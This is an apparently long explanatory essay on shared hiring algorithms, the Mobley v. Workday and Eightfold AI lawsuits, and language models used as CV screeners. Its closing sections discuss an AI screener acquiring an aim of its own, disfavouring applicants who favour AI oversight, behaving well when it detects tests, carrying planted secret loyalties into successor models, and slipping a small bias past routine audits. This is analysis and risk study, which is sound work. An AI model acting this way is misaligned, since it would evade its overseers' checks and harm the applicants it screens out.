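
Peng and Garg model a job market in which all firms set the same cut-off, make offers to everyone above it, and fill all their jobs. If the firms use separate algorithms, a candidate gets a job when their highest score is above the cut-off. Peng and Garg prove that, in this case, the chance that only the best candidates get jobs approaches 100% as the number of firms grows. A shared algorithm gives each candidate only one score, so adding firms does not correct its errors.

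The proof assumes that very large errors are rare enough. If they are common, a candidate's highest score mostly reflects luck, and with many firms, separate algorithms pick candidates no better than a lottery would. In the model, sharing an algorithm also benefits successful candidates, because every firm makes them an offer and they can work for the one they like best.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that real firms make independent errors. Hiring managers tend to overrate attractive candidates and underrate those with non-native accents, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Firms gain less from ranking candidates separately as their errors overlap more.

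They also propose using an ensemble to share a ranking without losing information. An ensemble combines many algorithms into one, for example by averaging each candidate's scores. In simulations with 1,000 candidates, firms that shared an ensemble hired the best people, firms with separate rankings did almost as well, and firms that shared an ordinary algorithm did somewhat worse.

A shared algorithm may also fail to learn about people it has underestimated. If the first few recruiters scroll past someone's profile, a hiring platform may rate that person as weak and stop showing the profile, so it never collects evidence that the rating was wrong. Hedden and Raghavan consider this perhaps the most compelling objection to shared algorithms.

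One study of shared screening uses a standard problem in computer science, the multi-armed bandit. A gambler faces several slot machines with unknown odds and learns about a machine only by playing it. A gambler who always plays the machine with the best record so far may abandon the best machine after an unlucky start. If all gamblers see the same records, they all abandon it together. If they are split into groups that do not share records, some group may keep playing it. For two machines, the study proves that gamblers who share all their records are more likely to misidentify the better one, given enough time.

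In hiring, firms cannot all take the same person, so some have to try lower-ranked candidates. Even so, in simulations with 100 candidates and 200 rounds of hiring, separate rankings led to better hires than a shared ranking and left society with a more accurate idea of who the best candidates were. An ensemble led to even better hires and left society about equally well informed. Li and others studied one large company's hiring data and found that an algorithm that gave extra credit to candidates it was uncertain about chose a more diverse group than algorithms that picked the candidates with the highest estimates.

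The ensemble may not be practical. To reproduce the variety of human recruiters, its builder would have to ask every hiring manager for an opinion on every candidate, which is the work the algorithm was meant to save. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge this difficulty. Their simulations show that a good shared ranking is possible, but give little reason to expect employers will get one.

### Selection by lottery

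Creel prefers that each firm randomise part of its screening, which she proposes in an unpublished manuscript that Hedden and Raghavan discuss. She draws on T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which judges a system by whether anyone could reasonably reject it. She argues that people whom every screen excludes could reasonably reject the system if a cheap and workable alternative would reduce such exclusion without merely moving it to someone else.

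Jain and colleagues favour choosing by lottery when the software cannot tell candidates apart. If two applicants score 0.55 and 0.53, and the scores are accurate only to within 0.05, an employer loses nothing, on average, by drawing lots between them. The researchers would also encourage employers to look for different skills from one another or to set different goals, such as hiring locally. They want regulators to compare rejections across employers, because no single firm can see whether its competitors also reject everyone with a gap in their CV.

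A lottery can bring an excluded applicant before someone who disagrees with the software, though it creates no jobs, so the total number of people hired stays the same. Suppose 90 employers share a screen that always rejects a particular applicant, and each passes a random 1% of rejected applicants to a recruiter. The chance that at least one recruiter sees the application is 1 − 0.99^90, or about 60%.

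The value of having a human consider an application depends on what that consideration is for. Creel holds that only applicants whom the screen passes to a human have had a chance at the job. Hedden and Raghavan disagree, comparing applicants who are screened out to a sports team that misses the playoffs but had a chance at the title when the season began. They describe Creel as officially neutral on whether human consideration is valuable for its own sake. They allow that some people might value it that way, but think it is often worth little to someone who does not get the job. That view underrates human consideration when the screen is wrong about someone, because a recruiter who reads the application can then change who gets hired. Their model leaves out this possibility because it has no human recruiters.

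They also question whether fairness requires a lottery between people of unequal merit. They find it far from obvious that people with weaker claims should still get some chance, though a smaller one, as the philosopher John Broome thinks. Employers that share an algorithm could also randomise its results, so a case for lotteries is not necessarily a case for separate algorithms.

### Who decides which people miss out

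Even if the number of people without jobs stays the same, it matters who can choose which people go without. Hedden and Raghavan do not calculate how much power a shared ranking would give the person who controls it, but their three-candidate example can be extended to do so.

Suppose someone wants C to go without a job. If the firms share a ranking, that person can put C last, and C's risk rises from one in three to certainty. If the firms rank separately and the person controls only Firm 2's ranking, C still gets a job whenever Firm 1 puts C first, so the risk is two in three. If the person controls only Firm 1's ranking, the risk is one in two.

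The difference is much larger in a bigger market. If 90 firms each rank 100 candidates separately and at random, each candidate has a 10% risk of not getting a job. If one firm refuses to hire a particular candidate, that person's risk rises to 11% at most. Whoever controls a shared ranking can raise it to 100%. Ten people go without jobs in every case, so nobody could detect the interference from the unemployment rate.

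These figures assume that firms follow the ranking without question and that candidates have nowhere else to apply. Real employers would weaken the effect by interviewing people and using other sources. But the calculation holds even if the ranking is accurate on average, since moving one person to the bottom of a list of thousands hardly changes its accuracy. An ensemble of models would not solve the problem, because somebody has to combine the scores.

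Fishkin comes close to this point. As Jain and colleagues explain, he wants a variety of paths to success and several authorities deciding what those paths are. The calculation supports him, because when authority is divided, no single decision-maker can close every path to a particular person.

Concentration may also make abuse easier to find and correct. Hedden and Raghavan argue that discrimination is easier to detect when results depend on one ranking than when they depend on many rankings and the order in which firms hire. An investigator who finds a fault in a shared ranking can have it fixed for every employer at once. But the vendor would have to grant access to the ranking, and the investigator would have to examine individual cases, because demoting one person would barely change any group's selection rate.

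## The lawsuit over Workday's screening tools

A lawsuit can make a vendor disclose records that it would not otherwise show researchers. The most closely watched American case of this kind is *Mobley v. Workday*. Derek Mobley, a rejected jobseeker, filed it in a federal court in California in February 2023. More than 11,500 organisations use software from Workday, which sells personnel, payroll and purchasing products, including one for handling job applications. According to Boursorama's translation of a Reuters report, this is the first lawsuit to broadly challenge the algorithms behind AI screening.

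No court has ruled on whether Workday's tools discriminate. The parties have spent nearly four years arguing over two preliminary questions: whether a vendor can be liable for rejections its customers send out, and whether thousands of rejected applicants can sue it together.

### What the software does and who sets it up

The case concerns three Workday features. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes them using Workday's court filings. Candidate Skills Match compares a CV with a job posting. Spotlight measures how well an application fits the position. Fetch searches an employer's past applicants for people who might suit a current vacancy, so it can affect people who never learn the job existed. Workday says two different companies built the features and trained them on different data.

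In a court brief, Workday (2025) compares its recruiting product to Microsoft Word because all customers buy the same program, choose which features to switch on, and use it as they like. Some may read every application, some may sort applicants into groups and reject a whole group by email, and others may look only at people someone recommended. Employers can also set a rule that automatically rejects anyone who answers no when asked if they will relocate, and choose whether the rejection email goes out immediately or later. Workday says these automatic rules involve no AI.

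Mobley also alleged that the software relied on pymetrics tests. Workday replied that customers can connect tests from other companies and display the scores, but that Workday does not supply or grade the tests.

Workday maintains that it does not recommend candidates or screen them out. Judge Rita Lin, who is hearing the case, was not convinced. According to Labor and Employment Law Insights, she pointed to Workday's website and its answers to the plaintiffs, which suggested that its tools class candidates as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". These labels don't reject anyone by themselves, but if a recruiter with 500 applications opens only the 60 labelled "strong", the other 440 people have been screened out, even though the employer could have read every application.

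### The vendor as the employers' agent

Mobley is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. He says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday and never got an offer. His claims rest on disparate impact, a legal theory that a practice can be unlawful because it affects groups unequally, even if nobody meant to discriminate.

He sued Workday, the company the employers had in common, rather than suing each employer over its own decision about him. He therefore had to show that employment discrimination law covers a software vendor. Lin dismissed his first complaint and let him try again. As Akin's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains, she held in July 2024 that Workday was not an employment agency, because nothing showed that it recruited candidates. But she found it plausible that employers had delegated part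 of their traditional role to Workday, rejecting some candidates and advancing others, which would make it their agent. Her reasoning depended heavily on how much the software automated and how much authority it had.

At that stage a judge takes the plaintiff's allegations as true and asks whether they amount to a plausible claim. Lin inferred an unequal effect from Mobley's complete lack of success across many employers and industries. She based her inference that the software had caused this effect partly on rejections that reached him early in the morning, outside office hours. She dismissed his claim that Workday discriminated on purpose.

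Those inferences would not be enough to win at trial. An employer's relocation rule can trigger an email at 2 a.m. without any AI. Workday says that Mobley could document only 20 of the applications when he testified, and that he had sometimes left relevant experience off his CV. Still, the run of failures is unusual. Mobley estimated that employers using Workday received 266 million applications in 2023 and made 24 million job offers, or about one for every 11 applications. If every application had that chance, only about one person in 13,000 would fail 100 times in a row. But real chances vary widely, and people who apply for jobs that suit them badly will fail far more often.

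### An age claim with 15,000 people

In February 2025 Mobley asked the court to let other applicants aged 40 or over join his age claim. American age discrimination law allows this through a "collective", which people must choose to join. Four people had already joined, and each said they had submitted more than 100 applications through Workday. One of them, Sheilah Johnson-Rocha, said she had submitted about 2,000 applications in total, most through Workday.

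Workday objected that these people had little in common. All four had admitted applying for jobs they were not qualified for, and one had been hired by Target after applying through Workday. Employers also used the software in different ways. If a tool learned from an employer's existing staff, as Mobley alleged, it might even favour older applicants at a company where most employees were over 40.

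Mobley (2025), in *Reply in Support of Plaintiff Derek Mobley's Notice of Motion*, answered that a disparate impact claim concerns a particular step in selection. Such a claim is proved with statistics, so whether a screen passes older people less often does not depend on any one applicant's qualifications. Any defence by Workday that the screen served a business need would also be the same for every applicant.

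Lin approved the collective on 16 May 2025. The test at this stage was lenient, similar to asking whether the claim was plausible, and she left the differences between applicants for later. Law and the Workplace's *AI Bias Lawsuit Against Workday Reaches Next Stage* (2025) reports that she described the shared injury as being "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates". She thought common evidence could show how much of any gap came from employers' preferences and how much from Workday's algorithms. Workday had warned that hundreds of millions of people might qualify. According to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), Lin replied that "allegedly widespread discrimination is not a basis for denying notice".

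Reports of this ruling included a misleading number. Law and the Workplace and Labor and Employment Law Insights both wrote that, by Workday's account, employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software. Workday's lawyers had extrapolated that number from Mobley's figures, not counted rejections. His estimate for 2023 leaves 242 million applications without an offer, and at that rate the four and a half years from September 2020 would produce about 1.1 billion. A Workday manager separately declared that customers had *received* more than 1.1 billion applications between 2020 and 2024. Both figures include applications that a recruiter read and turned down, and applications to employers that had not switched on any AI, and nobody has published a count of rejections by AI.

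More than 15,000 people had joined the collective by October 2026, according to Infobae.

### The rulings of 2026

In January 2026 Workday tried to end the age claim, arguing that the law protects only existing employees, not job applicants, from disparate impact. The federal appeals courts for the Seventh and Eleventh Circuits have taken that view. HR Dive (2026) reports that Lin rejected it on 6 March, partly because she found the long-standing contrary view of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) persuasive. A higher court could still side with Workday on appeal. Because Lin has already dismissed the claim of intentional age discrimination, that would leave the 15,000 people with no age claim in the case.

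Lin also dismissed several claims in March but allowed the plaintiffs to rewrite them. The plaintiffs had not explained how the tools would disadvantage one of them, who had survived cancer and had asthma. They now alleged that the software used gaps in employment, medical leave and other patterns that often accompany illness. They also said that Workday designed and ran its tools from its California headquarters, so California law should apply even to jobs elsewhere.

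On 22 June Lin let most of the revised complaint go ahead. ITPro's *'The claims in the suit are false'* reports that she kept the claim about proxies for illness and dropped one on behalf of Asian Americans on procedural grounds. Workday had argued that it made no sense to apply Californian law to a Texan seeking work from a Texan employer in Texas. Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire* explains that Lin accepted the connection to California as sufficient for now because the plaintiffs alleged that the scores and rejections came from there. If the ruling stands, a vendor's home state could regulate its screening of people across the country.

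Private suits matter more now because the federal government has withdrawn from this area. The EEOC backed Mobley when Workday tried to have the case dismissed. But in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights law. The order does not prevent individuals from suing.

### Common questions, different answers

The plaintiffs asked in September 2026 to turn the case into a class action covering race, sex, age and disability. A class action automatically covers everyone who fits the class definition unless they opt out, so the plaintiffs need stronger proof that the common issues outweigh the individual ones. According to Hoff (2026), they argue that the case is too expensive and complex for people to bring on their own.

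The plaintiffs mainly argue that Workday ran the same screening logic for all its customers, so a court can decide once whether it has an unequal effect. According to a summary of their statistics by Duane Morris, a law firm that defends employers, rejection rates differed from expected rates by more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. The plaintiffs also say that many rejections arrived very soon after the application, often at night or at weekends.

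A gap of 18 standard deviations is almost certainly not due to chance, but it can still be small. Suppose a million people from each of two groups apply, and 50% of one group and 48.7% of the other pass. The difference is about 18 standard deviations, yet the impact ratio is 0.97, far above the four-fifths threshold. Such a gap could also appear if one group applied more often for jobs that most applicants don't get. To blame the software, the plaintiffs need to compare applicants for similar jobs and show that its scores caused the gap.

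Workday answered on 10 November with two filings that opposed the class and asked Lin to break up the age collective. It called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue, and argued that a court would have to examine each job to find out whether the employer had delegated anything. It said most of its customers had never used the skills-matching feature. A finding about Spotlight would also reveal little about Candidate Skills Match if different companies had built them from different data. Lin could perhaps meet that objection by certifying a separate class for each feature, but differences in how employers used a feature would remain.

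The material most damaging to the plaintiffs' case concerns the people who joined the collective. To belong, members must have submitted an application that Workday's AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened. Workday says there is no evidence of this for the overwhelming majority. In their declarations, the plaintiffs described applying to 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and nearly 500 that had not. They reported rejection or silence from both groups. If fewer than one in five of these employers used the features, the features cannot have caused most of the rejections.

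But the comparison does not show that the software is unbiased. Most applicants fail at most employers, so rejection and silence would be common with or without AI. A useful test would compare how often older and younger applicants passed at each kind of employer. Bot Mutiny reports that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data they obtained did not include it, and offered no opinion on what caused the disparities.

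Those gaps in the evidence are partly due to how hiring software works. Workday says its contracts prevent it from seeing applicants' personal data, so the plaintiffs have had to subpoena dozens of its customers. Several plaintiffs had also left dates off their CVs to hide their age. Applicants cannot normally tell whether a feature was turned on, and an employer that knows has little reason to tell them. So the vendor can be right that people have not proved its software scored them, even though no one has shown that it didn't.

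Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026) gave the same date in late November. If she breaks up the collective, Workday wants her to dismiss the members' claims but leave them free to sue individually. That freedom would be worth little to most of them, because few people would pay an expert to analyse a vendor's algorithm over a job they might not have got anyway.

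### Eightfold and the right to see a file

A second lawsuit concerns applicants not knowing how employers score them. On 20 January 2026, two jobseekers, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik, sued Eightfold AI, a hiring vendor whose customers include Microsoft, PayPal and Bayer, in a California state court. Their main claim is under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law best known for regulating credit files. Jacobs explains in *Lawsuit targets AI hiring systems used by Microsoft and Salesforce* that the law also covers companies that compile reports on people's characteristics for employers.

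According to National Law Review's *Groundbreaking Lawsuit Tests Whether AI Hiring Tools Trigger FCRA Compliance*, the plaintiffs allege that Eightfold combines applications with LinkedIn profiles, location data and records of online activity, and estimates each person's "likelihood of success" in the job. They say applicants neither know about nor consent to these profiles. Eightfold denies this, and its spokesperson, Kurt Foeller, told Reuters that the company does not scrape social media and relies on information from candidates and employers.

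Eightfold moved the case to federal court in March and asked the court to dismiss it in April. The company argued that it makes software for employers' internal use and is not a reporting agency, according to MLex's *Eightfold AI moves to dismiss US privacy case* (2026). On 1 October, *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law* (Mills, 2026) still treated the suit as an ongoing test of the theory.

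The law's definition is the main obstacle for the plaintiffs. TechTarget's *The legal mistake courts should avoid in Eightfold AI lawsuit* compares Eightfold to a company that sells database software, which does not become a reporting agency just because its customers store personal data in it. That analogy is too generous, because Eightfold also scores the people in the database. But training a model on a billion other people's careers is different from assembling a file on one applicant. If Eightfold uses only what applicants and employers give it, the comparison with a credit bureau is much weaker. In 2024 the federal consumer finance regulator issued guidance suggesting that such scores probably counted as consumer reports, but the Trump administration withdrew it.

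### What each theory would change

If vendors can be employers' agents, Workday will have a reason to look for unequal effects across all its customers, which no single employer can see. A court order to fix a tool could also improve screening at every employer that uses it. If vendors cannot be agents, applicants will have to sue employers separately, and no single defendant may be responsible for the full effect of a disadvantage repeated at hundreds of companies.

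Agency liability depends on employers having delegated decisions to the vendor, so a vendor might protect itself by calling its scores advice and having a recruiter click "reject". That would help applicants only if the recruiter read the applications. The vendor could keep much of its influence over who gets a job while becoming harder to sue.

Under the credit-reporting theory, plaintiffs don't have to prove discrimination, only that the vendor broke the rules for handling reports. National Law Review's *Scoring Applicants?* (2026) lists what Eightfold might have to provide: clear disclosure, a request for permission, and a way for applicants to see, dispute and correct information before an employer acts on it. Damages are $100 to $1,000 per wilful violation, so one such violation for each of a million applicants could cost between $100 million and $1 billion.

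These rights would reduce a vendor's control over what applicants know, but the vendor would still decide what counts in their favour. Applicants could correct a file that credited them with three years' experience instead of eight, but they would have no error to dispute if the file was accurate and the model marked them down for a career break. Disclosure would still tell them who had scored them. Kyle Behm, who learned of the shared algorithm only after repeated rejections, could have known the vendor's name when he first applied.

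## Language models as screeners, and what a hidden preference could do

An applicant who learns which vendor scored them may still not know whose model the vendor used. Pymetrics trained its models on the game play of its clients' own employees. A vendor can now write instructions instead of collecting data about good employees, and send each CV to a general language model, such as OpenAI's GPT or Anthropic's Claude, that another company trained on text of every kind. This makes a screening product cheap to build, and it gives part of the judgement to a model developer that the applicant and the employer may have no dealings with.

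### How a language model screens a CV

The vendor's software assembles one long text containing an instruction (for example, to rate the candidate from 1 to 10), the job criteria, the CV, and the required answer format. The model generates a reply, and the software extracts the score from it. The score is then used with a threshold or a ranking, as in any other screen.

The criteria usually come from the job advert. For example, in *Can AI Judge You?* (2026), a test of four models that anyone can download and run, the researchers had GPT-5.6 sort each advert into required and preferred qualifications. They assumed that a candidate with every required qualification should at least reach the shortlist. They had each of the four models score each of 210 CVs 20 times, because a model can give different answers about the same CV even at the setting meant to minimise randomness.

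The vaguer the screening criteria, the more a model's decisions depend on how its developer trained it. Suppose an advert for a nurse asks for a licence, three years on a ward and "strong communication skills". Any competent model can check for the licence, but it judges communication skills by what it learned in training about how good communicators write, a standard that neither the employer nor the vendor wrote down.

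Models also react to features of a CV that are not among the hiring criteria. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening*, invented candidates at set levels of competence and wrote several CVs for each, with the same evidence but different wording, layout and polish. Across six set-ups, models that could tell strong candidates from weak ones did not necessarily make consistent decisions about the same candidate. Models may also perform better on tidy test material than on real CVs. In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026), the models' validity scores were on average 0.09 lower on real CVs from a Reddit forum than on the main test set, and the models more often failed to choose between candidates when they should have.

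If ten vendors build on the same model, an employer that switches between them may get much the same judgements through a new interface. When the developer updates the model, all ten products may start scoring people differently, even if no vendor has changed anything. Vendors can protect themselves by staying on the old version until the developer retires it, testing the new one on stored CVs, or moving to a competitor's model. They also still write the instructions. A developer can therefore change how a type of applicant is treated across many employers, but has much less influence over any one vacancy.

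### Different models, similar mistakes

Employers could try to avoid this dependence by using different models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, tested how much variety that would bring. They first looked at 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with a third of the time by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common, even when different companies built them.

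The researchers then had 20 models from five companies rate 60 CVs against 30 job adverts, and rated 450 of the 1,800 combinations themselves. They counted the difference between a model's rating and the human one as the model's error. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between errors was about 0.65, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both models came from the same company, the correlation was only 0.02 higher, which could be chance. The 0.65 is probably somewhat too high, because whenever the human rating was off, every model appeared to make the same mistake.

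In a simulated job market, each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had chosen independently, 0.75^20, or about 0.3%, of applicants would have had no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% had none. If all the firms had used one model, the figure would have been 75%. Kim and colleagues point out that some of the applicants without interviews may have been unsuitable.

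The results changed when each firm had one job to fill and applicants could choose between offers. Applicants who found work got jobs they liked better if all firms shared a model, as Peng and Garg, who worked on the study, had predicted in theory. Sharing a model also made applying widely less useful. Someone who sent 30 applications was then about twice as likely to find work as someone who sent one, compared with seven times as likely when firms chose at random. Firms hired best with the newest models, whose accuracy made up for their similarity, so firms have little reason to pick an unusual model for variety.

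In the interview simulation, a mix of 20 models still left far fewer applicants without an interview than a single shared model would have. A mix also divides control, because a developer that changes its own model doesn't change the other 19.

### Do models favour their own writing?

Applicants increasingly write with the same models that employers use to screen them. If a model scores its own prose higher, an applicant's choice of writing tool could affect their chances, and a developer that sells both the writing tool and the screening tool would profit. "Preference" here means a stable tendency in a model's choices, whether or not the model wants anything.

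The best-known hiring experiment is in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025). The researchers took 2,245 CVs that people had written before language models were widespread and had several models write a new opening summary for each. A model then compared its own summary of a person with the human one and chose the stronger. After adjusting for length, tone and other features of the writing, the researchers found a self-preference of 67% to 82% among the larger models. This figure is the probability that a model chooses its own summary minus the probability that it chooses the human one, so GPT-4o's 82% means it would choose its own about 91% of the time and the human one about 9%.

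Real screening gives a model more information than this experiment did. Here the model saw no job advert or work history, so it had little to judge except style. The researchers also simulated shortlisting four of ten CVs for interview. The ten CVs came from five people, each entered once with a human-written summary and once with the model's. The version with the model's summary was 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, depending on the occupation.

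Xu and colleagues tried two remedies. Telling the model to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the text cut the gap from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o and from 79% to 30% for Llama 3.3. Adding two very small models and taking a majority vote cut it to 30% for GPT-4o and 23% for Llama 3.3. But small models may be poor judges of candidates, and a smaller gap does not mean that the three models together chose better people.

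The experiment also leaves open whether a model prefers its own text in particular or any text written by a model. The researchers had models compare their own summaries with another model's, and the results were mixed. GPT-4o chose DeepSeek-V3's summaries over its own. When the researchers used human judgements to measure quality, no model showed a statistically significant preference for its own summaries.

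Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, found that language models also favor model-written text outside hiring. Five models chose between items based on two descriptions, one written by a person and one by a model. For consumer products, the models chose the item with GPT-4's description 89% of the time, compared with 36% for human judges. The gap was smaller for scientific papers (78% against 61%) and films (70% against 58%). There were only 13 human judges, so their figures are rough. Yu (2025), in *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, objected that nobody told the models who had written each description, so they may have responded to something other than authorship.

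The five models in that study had judged each other's writing as well as their own. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) used those judgments to test whether a model's text won more often when the same model was the judge. For products, it won 78.8% of the time when the same model judged and 77.5% when another did. Across all three kinds of item, the difference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6, so it may be zero. The analysis had a 97% chance of detecting a true difference of five points. The models all date from 2024 or earlier, and Żatuchin declares an interest as the owner of a company that measures how AI systems describe brands. The calculation uses the original study's public data, so others can check it.

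Studies of other tasks have also found that self-preference shrinks, but does not disappear, under closer testing. A model that cannot answer a question may choose its own wrong answer because it cannot tell which answer is right. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) allowed for this by checking how the same model voted when another model had written the answer. Only 51% of the earlier examples of self-preference remained statistically significant, though they contained 89.6% of the measured effect. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) found that strong models often favour their own answers because those answers are correct, and that unjustified favouritism persists mainly where the model does the task badly. In a 2026 study that Żatuchin cites, 20 models judged pairs of texts of equal quality, and eight favoured their own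 text while nine marked it down.

*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) is the newest hiring study and the closest to real screening. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 50 candidates for each of ten jobs, and nine of those models then scored the applications from 1 to 10, producing 414,000 evaluations. When the evaluators saw only the letter, the most favoured writing model gained 0.45 points on average and the least favoured lost 0.53. When they also saw the CV, the largest gain fell to 0.12, the strongest preference for a model's own letters was 0.22 points, and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed practically no preference for its own.

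Small differences in score can still change who makes a shortlist. In the worst combination, the 25 stronger candidates for a job used a small free model and the 25 weaker ones used a leading commercial model. The letters displaced about 1.8 of the stronger candidates from the shortlist, and random variation in the scores displaced about two more. The CVs and adverts were real, but none of the candidates had applied for these jobs.

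Pagan and colleagues traced most of the effect to measurable features of the writing, above all how closely a letter matched the advert. The two models that an applicant can run free on a laptop fared worst. Laurito and colleagues had warned of such a "gate tax", the price people must pay for a good model in order to be taken seriously.

Together, these experiments are much stronger evidence that models share a preference for certain kinds of model-written text than that each model prefers its own. The shared preference can disadvantage people who write their own applications, but it gives no single developer much control, because applicants can get the preferred kind of text from a competitor's product.

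### What a system would need to hold leverage itself

A model that prefers neat cover letters doesn't advance any goal of its own by doing so. For an AI system to have leverage in its own right, its preference would have to push decisions in the same direction across many cases, since random errors cancel out. The system would also need discretion, meaning cases where the criteria leave room for judgment and no human looks closely. Many copies would have to act alike, and the people responsible would have to be bad at noticing the pattern.

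Copies of a model can act alike without communicating because they are the same trained network. If a thousand employers use the same version, any tendency in it affects all of them.

*LLM Nepotism in Organizational Governance* (2026) tested a preference that would matter more than one for prose style. The researchers rewrote only the self-introductions in 566 real CVs, so that the same candidate sounded either trusting of AI or keen on verification, accountability and human oversight. Most of the models ranked the sceptical version lower, although differences in qualifications had a larger effect. If an employer used such a model to hire auditors or safety staff, it would tend to screen out the applicants most inclined to check AI systems, even if no person or AI intended it.

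Hiring is most vulnerable where the screener has discretion. A screening model can reject applicants, but it cannot give anyone a job, because interviewers meet the people it lets through. They never meet the people it rejects, so a hidden preference faces less resistance when it excludes applicants than when it promotes them.

### Accident, sabotage or an aim of its own

A hidden preference could arise by accident from the text a model learned from. Nobody steers such a preference, and it gives nobody leverage unless someone discovers and exploits it. But it can still benefit the company that built the model. Dubash and Friedler (2026), in *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations*, found that models ranked their own company's products 0.2 positions higher than benchmark results would justify. A company might want that result, but it could also have come from training data that happened to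 include more praise for the company's products. The rankings alone cannot show whether the preference was deliberate or accidental.

Someone could also plant a preference. A vendor's employee might change the instructions that accompany every CV, but colleagues who read the instructions could find the change and undo it. An employee of the model developer who interfered with training could do more lasting damage, because the preference would be stored in billions of numbers that nobody can read line by line, and would carry over to every product built on the model. An outsider would first have to break in or influence the training material. In all these cases, the person who planted the preference has the leverage and uses the system as a tool.

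Third, a model could acquire an aim during training that its developer did not choose. Training rewards behaviour, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. A screener with its own aim would choose applicants to further that aim. It might reject AI critics who apply to a regulator but ignore applicants' views when screening for a bakery, whereas an accidental bias against sceptical language would probably appear in both cases. It might also behave well whenever it detected signs of a test.

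Nobody has publicly documented a hiring, benefits or ranking system that pursued aims of its own. The documented problems have more ordinary explanations, such as unrepresentative training data, badly chosen thresholds and decisions by the people in charge. This is only somewhat reassuring, because few people have looked. An employer that finds a gap in selection rates can't tell from the gap alone whether it was caused by an accident, a saboteur or the model's own aims.

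### Two arguments about losing control

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control of their institutions without any AI system scheming against them. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI does people's work more cheaply, competition pushes each organisation to use it, even if everyone would prefer a different overall result. As institutions need people less, strikes and boycotts lose their force, and elections may too. Losing power in one area also makes it harder to keep power in others, as when companies that no longer need many workers lobby for laws that suit them.

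Screening is a small part of that story. Using software for it removes the personnel staff who would bend a rule or object to a bad one. Kulveit also worked on the product experiments of Laurito and colleagues, who describe a more speculative route in which AI agents that favour AI-written offers might come to trade mainly with each other, leaving people at the margins of the economy.

One objection is that voters and owners keep their legal authority and can use it before they lose their economic weight. Their success would depend largely on whether they noticed in time and agreed on what to do. Another objection is that firms that treat people badly lose customers, though this restrains firms only while those customers have incomes. The argument also assumes that AI will replace most human labour. If it did, control over hiring would matter less because there would be fewer jobs. Today's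 hiring screens control access to work that employers still want people to do, so they are at most an early and minor example of what the argument describes.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) warns that a small group could use AI to seize power. Anyone seizing power has always needed the cooperation of many people, including soldiers and officials who can refuse, but AI systems that replaced them might not refuse. The paper is particularly concerned with secret loyalties, where a system appears to serve an institution but works for somebody else. If AI systems help build their successors, a loyalty planted once could pass from one generation to the next.

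A screening model with a secret loyalty could favour one faction's supporters for posts in a ministry, an army or an AI company. This would be a slow way to take power. The bias would have to last for years, survive updates to the model and get past human interviewers, and anyone who knew about it could expose it. Davidson and his co-authors worry more about AI replacing officials than about AI choosing them, but their argument that AI reduces the number of people needed to take power also applies to hiring. Corrupting a civil service used to require the help of many recruiters, but a few engineers might be enough to corrupt the model that all the recruiters use.

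Neither argument requires the AI system to have aims. In the first, nobody in particular gains control, and in the second, a few people do. The argument that a system could hold leverage for itself also requires that training can produce a lasting aim that developers fail to detect. The screening experiments do not test this, because a system can have a stable preference without having any aim.

### How a small tilt escapes notice

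A hidden preference could affect many applicants without showing up in a routine bias audit. Suppose a model would pass 50% of applicants from each of two equally qualified groups, but a hidden preference lowers one group's rate to 48%. For every million applications from that group, 20,000 more fail. The impact ratio is 48/50, or 0.96, far above the four-fifths threshold below which the audit would flag a problem.

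A statistical test would need a large sample. By convention, researchers accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. The number of applications needed in each group is then about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.50 × 0.50 + 0.48 × 0.52) / (0.50 − 0.48)² ≈ 9,800.

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to the 5% significance level and the 80% power. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap to one point would roughly quadruple the required sample size. The table gives the chance of detecting the two-point tilt at various sample sizes.

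| Applications in each group | Extra rejections in the disfavoured group | Chance of detecting the tilt |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 10 | 10% |
| 1,200 | 24 | 17% |
| 5,000 | 100 | 52% |
| 9,800 | 196 | 80% |
| 20,000 | 400 | 98% |

The average position in the pymetrics data drew about 2,400 applications, which corresponds to the second row if they are split evenly between two groups. An employer with one such vacancy would probably miss the tilt. If it did find a gap, it could reasonably suspect chance, since about one in 20 employers with a perfectly fair screen would find one too.

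Suppose that 100 such employers combine their records. Each group then has 120,000 applications, and the gap is nearly ten times its standard error, which practically rules out chance. Pooling hid the racial gaps at pymetrics because it mixed jobs with different patterns. But a preference that favors the same group everywhere becomes easier to detect when records are pooled, especially if the analyst measures the gap within each job before combining the results.

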